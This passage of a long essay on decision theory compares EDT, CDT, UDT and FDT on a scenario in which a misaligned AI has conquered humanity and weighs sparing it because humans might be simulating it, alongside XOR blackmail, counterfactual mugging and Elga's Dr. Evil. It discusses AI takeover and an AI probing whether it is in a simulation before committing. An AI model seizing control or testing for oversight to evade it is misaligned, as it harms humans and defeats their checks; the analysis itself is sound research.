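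A simulator could do the same by varying the colour of the room. Suppose that the AI's control room can be any of 1,000 shades of grey. If the AI won, the real room has one shade at random. If humans won, they give each of the 1,000 copies a different shade. The AI sees shade 417. Some copy was certain to see that shade if humans won, but the chance was 1 in 1,000 if the AI won. The halfer therefore updates its probability that humans won from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0009), which is about 0.991, the thirder's figure. The shade is no reason to decide differently, so the AI still expects every copy to choose as it does and still counts the full payment, which brings back the double counting.

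Real observations are full of irrelevant detail, so this is arguably the normal case. Some halfers would resist the trick by asking what share of all observers have their evidence, a share that needn't change when a simulator repaints the rooms. But DiGiovanni notes that a different set of bets guarantees a loss for an EDT agent who updates this way.

### XOR blackmail

A simpler objection to EDT doesn't involve copies. The philosopher David Lewis accused the theory of "managing the news", meaning that its followers choose acts for indicating good outcomes rather than for causing them. Newcomb's problem is a poor test of this charge because FDT also recommends one-boxing. XOR blackmail is a better test because only EDT recommends paying, while FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

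Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and very accurate predictor has found out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter if either there are no termites and she will pay the predictor 1,000 dollars on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

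| What she does on reading such a letter | If she has termites | If she has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | No letter comes; she loses 1,000,000 | The letter comes; she loses 1,000 |
| Refuses | The letter comes; she loses 1,000,000 | No letter comes; she loses nothing |

An updateful EDT agent has received the letter, so she considers only the two cases in which it arrives. If she pays, she has no termites and loses 1,000 dollars, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses 1,000,000 dollars, so she pays.

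A CDT agent reasons that paying won't change whether she has termites. Whatever probability she gives to an infestation, paying makes her 1,000 dollars poorer. An FDT agent compares the rows of the table. Her decision procedure affects whether the predictor writes to her, but not whether she has termites. Levinstein and Soares put the expected loss from paying at 1,001,000 × P(termites) + 1,000 × P(no termites), and from refusing at 1,000,000 × P(termites), so refusing always has the lower expected loss. Their formula includes a 1,000 dollar payment from a payer with termites, although she would never receive the letter. Without that payment, paying still costs 1,000 × P(no termites) more in expectation, or 990 dollars if 1 house in 100 has termites.

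Being the kind of agent that pays costs more in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. An AI that trades shares faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million. If the AI is the kind that pays, the researcher can collect whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so the AI's expected loss is $100.2 million. If it is the kind that refuses, its expected loss is $0.6 million.

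Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* that this isn't blackmail in the ordinary sense, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything. This also limits what the case can show about simulators, since paying is correlated with having no termites only because the predictor chose when to write. In the sparing case, the humans really do base their reward on what the copies do, so one can consider it foolish to pay the predictor but sensible to spare humanity. EDT does not distinguish between these two kinds of correlation.

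A standard defence of EDT, developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells, is that an agent can notice her own inclinations before she acts. If she has already learned the bad news from her inclinations, the act is no further evidence of it, and she has no reason to avoid the act. Soares and Fallenstein designed their case so that this defence fails. The predictor responds to what the agent finally does, and given the letter, her final act is still evidence about the news, however well she knows her inclinations. The defence also fails for exact copies, whose final choices match the agent's whatever she felt beforehand.

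DiGiovanni accepts a verdict that EDT's critics find absurd, that an agent who receives the letter should pay unless she has already committed herself to refusing. Once a perfect predictor has sent the letter, it is logically impossible for her to refuse and have no termites, so that outcome isn't one of her options. An EDT agent who thinks about such letters before any arrive can and should commit herself never to pay, because that commitment is no evidence of termites and saves her money.

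The predictor's method could also matter. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that if the predictor simulates the agent, the agent reading the letter may be the simulation, which makes her reasoning "more updateless". Another forum post, *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, similarly finds that an agent's doubt about whether she is the simulation lets EDT succeed when both boxes are transparent.

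In the termite case, the effect depends on how the owner forms her self-locating beliefs. Suppose that the predictor always runs one simulation in which she reads the letter, and that the simulated owner cares about the real owner's money. For a halfer, reading the letter is no evidence about termites, because someone reads it in every case. She keeps the probability at 1% and refuses to pay, because she expects to lose 10,990 dollars if she pays and 10,000 if she doesn't.

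A thirder weights each possibility by its number of readers. If she pays, there are two readers when the house is clean and one when it is infested, so she puts the chance of termites at about 0.5%. If she refuses, the counts are reversed and the chance is about 2%. Her expected losses are about 6,000 dollars for paying and 19,800 for refusing, so she pays, even though she fully accounts for the possibility that she is a simulation.

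### Updateful and updateless EDT

One response to all these cases is to keep EDT's use of correlations but stop the agent from updating. DiGiovanni calls this *updateless* EDT. It picks the policy with the best expected outcome according to some prior. In the sparing case, the updateless agent uses the 0.1 and the 10 planets directly, without estimating the probability that it is a copy, so it makes the same choice under halfing and thirding. It refuses the deal with a total payment of 0.01 planet, and it doesn't pay when it receives the termite letter.

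The updateless version is technically difficult to make precise. An agent that chooses single acts rather than whole policies has to condition on something like "I do this if I see that" without conditioning on having seen it. *Conditioning on Conditionals* notes that it isn't obvious what this should mean.

DiGiovanni defends the updateful version together with thirding, or with the kind of halfing that considers the share of observers. He first answers the Dutch book. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, and nobody can exploit her. If she can't, she wakes with good evidence for tails, which makes the second bet worth taking. The two bets together lose money, but she never got to choose them as a plan. The world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", so he sees no reason for her to decide as if it still might.

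DiGiovanni argues that an agent can believe in thirding even if she would commit herself to ignoring it, because a commitment removes options and EDT only ranks the options that remain. He grants that someone could take ex ante optimality as a basic principle of rational choice. But then the Dutch book adds little, because it persuades only people who already hold that principle.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the double counting even where there is no sure loss. He imagines a calculator that is right 99% of the time and reports that some mathematical statement is true. He thinks an agent should clearly bet at odds matching 99% confidence, and that a bet requiring 99.9% confidence is very bad. An EDT agent that updates on the display, and also counts the winnings of everyone else who would see it and bet, can accept the bad bet. DiGiovanni answers that each step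 is reasonable on its own. If the agent's evidence favours a world, it should think that world more likely, and if its choice determines what many others do there, it should count what they get.

To act well by ex ante standards, an EDT agent must be a halfer if it cares about its copies and a thirder if it is selfish. If it converts to CDT, it must become a thirder. But the probability that humans won the war doesn't depend on whether the AI is generous or which decision theory it prefers. DiGiovanni calls fitting beliefs to values and decision theories in this way "bizarrely ad hoc", and he can't think of another subject on which people's beliefs should follow their values.

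Halfing can also undercount the copies. DiGiovanni adapts a case in which ten people wait in separate cubicles while God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God gives a red jacket to one of them at random, and on tails to all ten. Everyone with a red jacket can take a bet that, say, pays 5 dollars on heads and costs 1 dollar on tails. Before the toss, each person's expected result from a policy of accepting is 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 dollars. A halfing EDT agent who is sure that all ten choose alike counts a loss of 10 dollars on tails and refuses. But if she thinks that her accepting raises each other person's probability of accepting by only 1/3, she counts a loss of 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4 dollars on tails. She then values the bet at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.50 dollars and accepts.

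The sparing case has the same weakness. If only half of the other copies' choices depend on the AI's, a halfer counts about 5 planets, expects to gain 0.5 and lose 0.9, and takes everything. A thirder also counts about 5 planets, but with a credence of 0.991, and will still accept far too little. Halfing gives the ex ante answer when the copies' choices match perfectly, and thirding gives it when they are independent. Neither gives it when the choices are partly correlated, as they probably would be for copies that differ a little from the original.

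DiGiovanni's defence makes it reasonable for a thirding EDT agent to accept 0.01 planet in total, given its evidence, but doesn't make the agent any harder to exploit. A commenter on the post argues that agents who foresee such choices will make themselves updateless, so almost every later agent will be updateless too. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent should do this when it can, but says that it should start from its beliefs at the time of the change, because it has no reason to undo updates it has already made. An AI will therefore refuse the bad deal if it binds itself before it learns who won, but will accept it if it first considers the matter in the conquered control room.

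### Paying to avoid a threat

An EDT agent who can't bind herself may instead avoid information that would change her choice. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that if she sees what is in the box, she will take both boxes whatever it contains, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only that box and probably find the million dollars in it, so she pays.

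The homeowner is in a similar position before any letter arrives. If she knows that she would pay after reading one, and the chance of termites is 1%, this disposition costs her $990 on average. She should be willing to pay someone up to that amount to burn the predictor's letters unread, provided that the predictor will foresee the burning too. Committing herself to refuse would achieve the same thing for free, but she must do either before she reads a letter.

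The thirding AI that would later accept 0.01 planet has even more to gain from ignorance. Before it has observed anything, it expects to lose 0.899 planet on average by making that choice. It would give up almost that much to ensure that neither it nor its copies ever heard of the humans' promise. A halfing AI has no such reason to avoid hearing the original offer of 10 planets, because it is glad ex ante that it will accept.

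Avoiding information is foolish when no later decision depends on it. Isaacs and Levinstein construct a case to show that an agent who follows EDT will sometimes pay to avoid it even then. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. He sees a light in each of two rounds, and it is red with probability 0.9 if he will be tortured and 0.1 if he will be freed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay 1 dollar to make the light red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

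If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of torture and he assigns it a lower chance. EDT therefore recommends paying, although people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. A halfer avoids this result, because he puts the chance at about 84% whether or not he pays. But varying the brightness of the lights, like painting the control rooms, ensures that he never has the same experience twice. Even a halfer then finds that paying lowers the chance from 90% to about 87%.

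Whether an evidential agent should give something up to avoid hearing a simulation threat depends on whether its ignorance would change what the simulators do. Suppose Dr. Evil expects to surrender if the Philosophy Defense Force's letter reaches him, and the Force makes duplicates only when it thinks a letter will work. If he shuts off his radio beforehand, he saves his mission and the Force has no reason to make a duplicate. But if the Force has already made one and would give it the same experiences that morning, he can't be sure that he isn't the duplicate. Shutting off the radio would then keep him from learning of the threat, but it wouldn't make the Force less likely to carry it out.

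An agent's willingness to pay to avoid information also exposes it to a new kind of exploitation. A predictor who knows that the homeowner would spend up to 990 dollars to avoid its letters could offer not to write to her in exchange for 900 dollars. She would accept unless she had already committed herself to refusing.

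## Updateless and functional decision theory: choosing a policy in advance

An agent that had decided in advance how to answer every possible letter would have no reason to pay for a predictor's silence, because no letter could lead it to make a choice it had wanted to avoid. Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives an agent this security without its having to commit itself beforehand. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a UDT agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, even those it never thought of.

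### How the agent chooses

In the sparing case, the AI starts from its prior, which is a 0.1 probability that humans win and a 0.9 probability that it does. It then lists what it might observe. It has to make a decision only if it sees a conquered planet, which it would see both as the real winner and as a copy. So it compares the policy of sparing humanity when it sees a conquered planet with the policy of taking everything.

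The AI scores each policy across both histories. Compared with taking everything, sparing humanity gains 10 planets with probability 0.1 and loses 1 planet with probability 0.9, so its expected gain is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 planet. The AI adopts that policy and carries it out when it later sees a conquered planet. Like an updateless EDT agent, it doesn't have to choose between halfing and thirding.

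McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the general rule as a formula. If f is a policy, E a possible history of the world and M(f, E) the probability of that history if the agent follows f, then the policy's expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all histories. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score, and on receiving an observation X it does f*(X). The scores don't depend on X, so the agent could calculate them once and never return to them.

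A fixed policy can still respond to evidence. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacing them. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and it receives a logarithmic score for its answer. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball the AI answers 4/9. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers.

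### From Dai's posts to functional decision theory

Dai set out the theory, then unnamed, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009). He imagines an AI that knows its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It considers what would follow from each output S could return on X. Dai treats the physical world as a program that runs S at one or more points. If the world runs S on X in two places, the AI's choice determines what happens in both, as well as the output of any other program that always gives the same answer as S. The AI chooses the output that gives the best outcome for the whole program. It never sets the probability of any world to zero, but it can ignore worlds where nothing depends on how S responds to X.

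This first version could fail to coordinate with itself, and Dai proposed a repair in 2010. A coin-toss example on LessWrong shows the problem. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between 10 and 20 dollars. The experimenters also simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that picks only its response to heads may take 10 dollars because it believes it would take 10 on tails. The repaired version, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies and picks the one that scores highest, which is to take 20 dollars whichever way the coin lands.

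The repair matters when a simulator paints its control rooms different shades of grey. Suppose again that each of the 1,000 copies sees its own shade, and that humans pay the 10 planets only if every copy spares humanity. An AI that chose its act for shade 417 alone might take everything because it expected to take everything at the other 999 shades. Under UDT 1.1, the AI scores the policy "spare humanity whatever the shade" at +0.1 planet and follows it. The simulator can't use the shades to trick the AI into accepting a total payment of 0.01 planet either, because the value of a policy doesn't depend on which shade the AI sees.

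Dai wrote his 2009 post partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was slow to publish timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017. UDT and FDT differ mainly in how an agent works out what would happen if its code gave a different output. An FDT agent represents the output of its decision function as a node in a graph, sets it to each possible value, and traces the consequences, much as a CDT agent does with its act. Dai hopes for a method closer to EDT. The agent would be uncertain about mathematical facts, including what its own code will return, and would condition on each possible answer. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, which applies the updateless approach to puzzles about self-location, also resembles EDT more than CDT. When the copies are exact, as in the sparing case, FDT and UDT agents expect the same consequences and make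 the same choice.

### What a simulator has to pay

Let R be the total payment that humans make if they win. A policy of sparing gains R with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q, so the AI spares humanity when

qR > (1 − q)c.

The number of simulations does not appear, so a simulator can buy such an agent's cooperation but can't get it more cheaply by running more copies. The price depends on how likely the AI thought a human victory was:

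| Prior probability that humans win | Total payment needed to save one planet |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 1 planet |
| 0.1 | more than 9 planets |
| 0.01 | more than 99 planets |
| 0.001 | more than 999 planets |

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi proposes paying ten planets for one. He expects the AI to notice that simulated AIs in its position outnumber real ones. An updateless AI that valued all planets equally would give this no weight and would accept his offer if its prior probability of a human victory was above 1 in 11.

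The calculation assumes that the AI values its copies' planets in full. If it instead cares only about what its average copy receives in each history, sparing humanity is worth 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.9 = −0.899 planets, the figure that a halfing CDT agent would reach. The dispute between halfing and thirding therefore persists as a dispute about the AI's preferences. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists this among the theory's open problems and asks where such preferences come from. He also notes that UDT leaves no room for values that refer to oneself, such as wanting a planet to be *mine*, though people seem to have them.

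Suppose that the AI finds proof that it is real. An agent following updateful CDT or EDT would then take everything. An updateless AI treats the proof as one more possible observation, for which its policy must specify an action. Suppose also that humans, if they win, will read the defeated AI's code and give it 10 planets only if it would have spared them even after finding such a proof. Sparing humanity with or without proof is still worth +0.1 planet. If the AI is sure to find the proof whenever it is real, a policy of taking everything on finding it is worth nothing, because the humans who win will give it nothing. The AI therefore spares humanity even though it knows that nobody will reward it.

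Humans have to word the offer carefully to get this result. If they reward only what the copies do, and no copy ever finds such a proof, the AI's best policy is to spare humanity when it lacks the proof and take everything when it has it. The copies then earn the 10 planets while the real AI keeps its own, so the policy is worth a full planet. Matolcsi partly closes this loophole by withholding the reward from any copy that starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has committed to leaving humans alone.

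### Counterfactual mugging

An AI that has the proof and still spares humanity is in the position of someone facing *counterfactual mugging*, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. In Dai's version, a very reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega has explained the setup and is asking for the money.

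The UDT agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the agent doesn't recalculate after seeing heads. CDT and EDT agents who are sure that they aren't in Omega's simulation refuse, though both would have committed to paying if asked early enough.

Omega doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose it predicts payment with probability a for an agent who would pay, and with probability b for one who wouldn't. Paying is the better policy when 0.5 × (a − b) × 10,000 exceeds 0.5 × 100, which happens whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01.

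In the notation of the sparing case, q is 0.5, R is 10,000 dollars and c is 100 dollars. Half of all agents with this policy lose 100 dollars and get nothing for it. The AI's policy in the sparing case does much worse in this respect, since it gives up a planet for nothing nine times out of ten.

### Objections to paying

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one, a principle it calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent violates this principle if it pays Omega, or if it spares humanity when it has proof that it is real.

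His own example has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will certainly kill her. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it predicted she would take the right-hand box. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box, because a policy of doing so saves 100 dollars in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, even though she is in the exceptional case and will die.

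Yudkowsky rejects the principle that an agent should do what is best within the branch of possibility she is in. Commenting on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he writes that an updateless mind "denies that this was ever the principle of rational choice". His answer is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who finds MacAskill's example compelling, since that person's intuition is that only the branch with the bomb matters now.

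The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He finds the theory's advice "insane" in several cases, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He spends more effort disputing the claim that FDT agents do better. He points out that CDT agents usually do better when we compare agents in the same situation. For example, if two agents each see a million dollars in a transparent box, the one who also takes the other 1,000 dollars gets more money. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see the million.

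Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent would count this. But the result would then depend on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes FDT agents for being FDT agents. A commenter replies that any decision theory could meet an enemy of that sort. Schwarz also thinks that the engineer could get most of the benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. One with a strong sense of pride would resist blackmail, for instance. (In the sparing case, an AI that valued humanity at more than a planet would spare it under any of the theories.)

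In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. He then accepts a miserable life to secure his own existence, even though he is already alive and nothing he does could change that. The same commenter objects that the story contradicts itself, since every ancestor would also need a reason to accept misery. Schwarz replies that he meant the father probably reasoned as the son does, and that he can't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

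His more technical complaint is about reasoning from a false mathematical supposition, such as that 7 × 8 is 54. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the agent's function in fact returns "one-box", then supposing that it returns "two-box" would let her derive both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the problem is still open. Dai's 2009 post has a similar gap, which he fills with an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

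### Caring about worlds that are not real

DiGiovanni's reason for updating is that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. This is also a reason to refuse Omega, since an agent that pays gives up money for the sake of a world it knows isn't real.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* provides the basis for an answer. Dai gives the AI preferences about how a range of possible worlds should run, and uses probabilities to represent how much each world counts. An agent with such preferences still cares about the tails world after seeing heads, just as a parent who is in a room with one child still cares about the other. Dai also suggests that a general decision theory should by default allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists. If Tegmark is right, the tails world exists, and someone in it gets the 10,000 dollars. But an agent who cares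 only about her own branch has no reason to adopt these preferences, even if she accepts Tegmark's idea.

In the discussion of Soto's essay, Dai also proposes a test that doesn't depend on what the agent cares about. An agent passes if it would keep its decision theory when it could adopt any other. An agent that updates would fail before the coin toss, because it would rewrite itself into one that pays. Soto uses a similar standard, which another commenter calls "a bit question-begging". A person can agree that it was wise to become a payer before the toss and still deny that someone who never did so has a reason to pay afterwards.

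The test can also count against UDT. Dai's 2023 post describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, who meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which type they are facing. The payoffs are the same as in the first section (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 if only one defects). If 90% of the population follows UDT, the UDT agents do best to cooperate, and they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they would not want to become updateless.

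*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a more modest defence. It keeps the same recommendations but treats paying as "cooperating with your past self", which it places outside decision theory. This makes paying Omega look less absurd, since most people see some point in sticking to a plan. On this view, though, someone who feels no loyalty to her past self makes no mistake by refusing.

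### Which prior?

An agent that accepts all this must still decide which prior to use. In the sparing case, q was 0.1 "before the AI observed anything about the outcome", but an AI learns about its prospects gradually. Suppose it estimated the probability of a human victory at 0.1 during training, and at 0.05 a month later after noticing how poor the humans' security was. Sparing humanity gains an expected 1 planet and loses 0.9 under the first estimate, but gains 0.5 and loses 0.95 under the second. The AI therefore spares humanity if it stopped updating during training and takes everything if it stopped a month later, and UDT's definition doesn't specify when to stop.

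Choosing a policy before learning anything doesn't help much. An agent that has learned nothing needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski imagines an agent that starts with a 50% chance of being born on a planet of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere else. The agent finds itself on Earth and still refuses Omega, because it chose its policy to earn the lizards' reward.

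The AI's calculation is just as fragile. Suppose its prior also contains a 1% chance that some third party wins and gives 20 planets to AIs that would take everything, which lowers the AI's own chance of winning from 90% to 89%. The expected value of sparing humanity is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.09 planets, so the AI takes everything. Later evidence against the third party would not change its decision.

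Demski also imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for another 100 dollars because of the same coin toss. Omega would have paid 10,000 dollars every week if the coin had landed the other way. Judged from before the toss, each request is as good a deal as the first, so the UDT agent keeps paying forever. Demski suspects that most people would feel foolish by the hundredth week, after paying 10,000 dollars.

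Demski considers one remedy in which the agent's prior catches up slowly. Each week the agent would use the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time would keep moving forward. It would pay Omega at first and eventually stop. Demski doesn't commit to this rule, but he thinks some compromise between updating and not updating is necessary.

Demski's *open-minded* version of UDT distinguishes learning about the world from learning which prior one ought to have had. Suppose that people want a superintelligent AI to act on humanity's own prior, and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They would surely want the AI to find out which is right and use it, rather than keep hedging between them. He thinks any real agent is in this position with its own prior, so it should update on which prior is right even if it remains updateless about coin flips. In the comments on the essay's LessWrong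 version, *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one commenter does not object to paying Omega every week, and regards the choice of prior as a problem for philosophy more than for learning.

The distinction is hard to apply to the AI with the conquered planet. It isn't supposed to update on having won. But winning easily is also evidence that humans never had a 10% chance, which would make 0.1 a poor prior. If open-mindedness lets the AI lower q to 0.05 for that reason, the humans lose their planet.

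Soto doubts that any general rule could settle such questions. He and Yudkowsky agree in their exchange that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and that its prior determines which of its acts should depend on what it learns. Soto worries that agents with different priors will differ on which acts should depend on what they learn, and may adopt policies that clash. A simulator has a similar problem, because it must guess what prior a hostile AI started with before it can know how much to offer.

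Dai, who founded UDT, writes in his 2023 post that he is now "really not sure" whether it is even on the right track. One problem he lists is how to be updateless about the results of one's own thinking as well as about observations. If an AI worked out from first principles that humans had been bound to lose, it would have observed nothing new, and it's unclear whether it should still act on the 0.1.

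## Should the agent believe it may be simulated?

A UDT agent can respond to the humans' offer without estimating how likely it is to be a copy, but an updateful agent needs that estimate. If an updateful agent is sure that it is real, it takes everything, so the humans can only sway it if it has some doubt. The debate about how much doubt it should have starts from Elga's Dr. Evil thought experiment.

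The letter from the Philosophy Defense Force opens with "Dear Sir" instead of a name because it is written for both Dr. Evil and his duplicate, whom the Force calls Dup. At every moment, Dup's experiences are indistinguishable to him from Dr. Evil's. The Force will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders.

Elga describes two ways Dr. Evil might reason. He might notice that he and Dup are in the same state of mind, conclude that he can't tell which of them he is, and surrender because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Or he might settle the question before any letter comes. At that point he is sure that he is Dr. Evil and that his battlestation is impregnable, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. He therefore resolves to stay certain that he is Dr. Evil whatever the Force does. He accepts that any duplicate should be just as certain and will be wrong.

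Elga thinks the second way of reasoning is mistaken, even though the original launches his bomb and comes to no harm by following it. Elga separates what Dr. Evil should do from what he should believe, and argues that after reading the letter Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil.

### The argument for equal credence

Elga argues that Dr. Evil's memories aren't good evidence that he is Dr. Evil, although they seem to be. He compares the case to that of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he shouldn't conclude that it is 1:00. Likewise, Dr. Evil and Dup both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind. Each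 can trust those memories as a record of Dr. Evil's childhood, but he can't conclude from them that the childhood was his own.

Elga's general principle, *Indifference*, concerns *centered worlds*. A centered world is a complete possible world with one person and one time marked in it. Under *Indifference*, an agent should give two centered worlds equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them have experiences they couldn't tell apart.

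Elga derives the principle from a series of cases about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep, and he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. To find out what Al should believe, Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and duplicate him however it lands. When Al wakes, there are four possibilities, because the coin may have landed heads or tails and he may be Al or the duplicate.

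In a further variation, *Coma*, the researchers wake only Al if the coin landed heads and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, because he has learned nothing about the coin. Waking in Coma gives him the same evidence as waking in the previous case and then hearing "either it was heads and you are Al, or it was tails and you are the duplicate". So in the previous case, "heads and Al" is one-ninth as likely as "tails and the duplicate". It is also one-ninth as likely as "tails and Al", because the coin has nothing to do with who he is. "Tails and Al" and "tails and the duplicate" are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, and the two heads possibilities get 5% each. Al should give a 50% chance to being the duplicate, and since the coin made no difference to the duplication, he should do the same when there is no coin.

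Elga admits that he is "not entirely comfortable" with the result, because it means the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and due for torture if it surrendered. On reading the letter, he would think he was probably one of those brains and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

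In the sparing case, indifference requires the AI to divide its credence evenly among the 1,000 copies. It doesn't determine how much credence the AI should give to being a copy at all, because the real AI and the copies never exist in the same world. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to different worlds, since we would then have to take the idea that we are brains in vats as seriously as the idea that we aren't. The AI's 0.991 credence that it is a copy comes from thirding and its estimate that humans had a 10% chance.

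### Two objections

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that Elga's derivation is circular. Suppose that Al wakes from the ordinary duplication 90% sure that he is Al. In Coma, the two remaining possibilities are then "heads and Al", with a weight of 0.1 × 0.9, and "tails and the duplicate", with a weight of 0.9 × 0.1. The weights are equal, so on waking he should give heads a 50% chance. He stays at 10% only if he was already 50% sure that he was Al, which is what Elga set out to prove.

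Elga told them by email that he could avoid circular reasoning by treating the claim about Coma as a premise that is plausible on its own. They accept the logic but don't find the premise plausible. There is some reason to accept it, though. The night before, an Al who is disposed to be 90% sure of his identity can foresee that whoever wakes will give heads a 50% chance, however the coin lands. That is odd, because the coin has only a 10% chance of landing heads.

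Even if the derivation fails, Dr. Evil isn't entitled to ignore the letter. Azhar and colleagues think equal credence is very reasonable when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They show that Dr. Evil could be 99.9% sure he is on the moon without contradicting himself, but they give no evidence that he is there.

Weatherson (2005) raises a different objection, to the 50% figure itself, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*. He relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty drawn by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same chance, but nobody has comparable grounds for putting an exact probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's question is also a case of uncertainty, and that Indifference wrongly derives an exact probability from ignorance.

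Weatherson applies this to Coma with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this, so she thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that he rolled a 2. Then she hears that Mack has won, so she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Because she knows nothing about horses, her precise 1 in 6 becomes vague. When Al wakes in Coma, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson says that Al's 10% credence in heads may become vague in the same way, and that lacking a reason to change it doesn't justify keeping it.

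Weatherson still treats Dr. Evil and Dup alike. He represents an uncertain belief by a range of probabilities, and Dr. Evil might assign a range of 0.2 to 0.8 both to being Dr. Evil and to being Dup. Suppose torture would be nine times as bad for him as losing his battlestation. Surrendering is then better whenever his credence in being Dup is above 0.1, so it is better across the whole range. If torture were only as bad as losing the battlestation, the threshold would be 0.5, and the range wouldn't determine whether he should surrender. Weatherson also allows a range from 0 to 1, which never determines this, however terrible the threat.

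Weatherson also argues that Indifference causes trouble when the number of duplicates has no limit. Dr. Evil captures Odysseus and rolls a fair die. If it lands on 6, he tortures Odysseus. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and rolls again for both. The group doubles each time until a 6 comes up. Odysseus, waiting for the roll, puts his chance of torture at 1 in 6. But however many Odysseuses there are in the end, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of them, so Indifference seems to make the chance greater than 1 in 2. This conflict is a good reason to doubt Indifference as a universal law, but a weaker reason to doubt it when the Force has one duplicate in one laboratory, or when humans have promised exactly 1,000 copies.

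### Differences between copies and originals

Dr. Evil might try dropping a pen to test whether he is Dup. If the laboratory is on Earth, a pen should fall much faster there than on the moon. The letter rules out this test by saying that Dup's experiences always match his, but real simulators would seldom match them perfectly.

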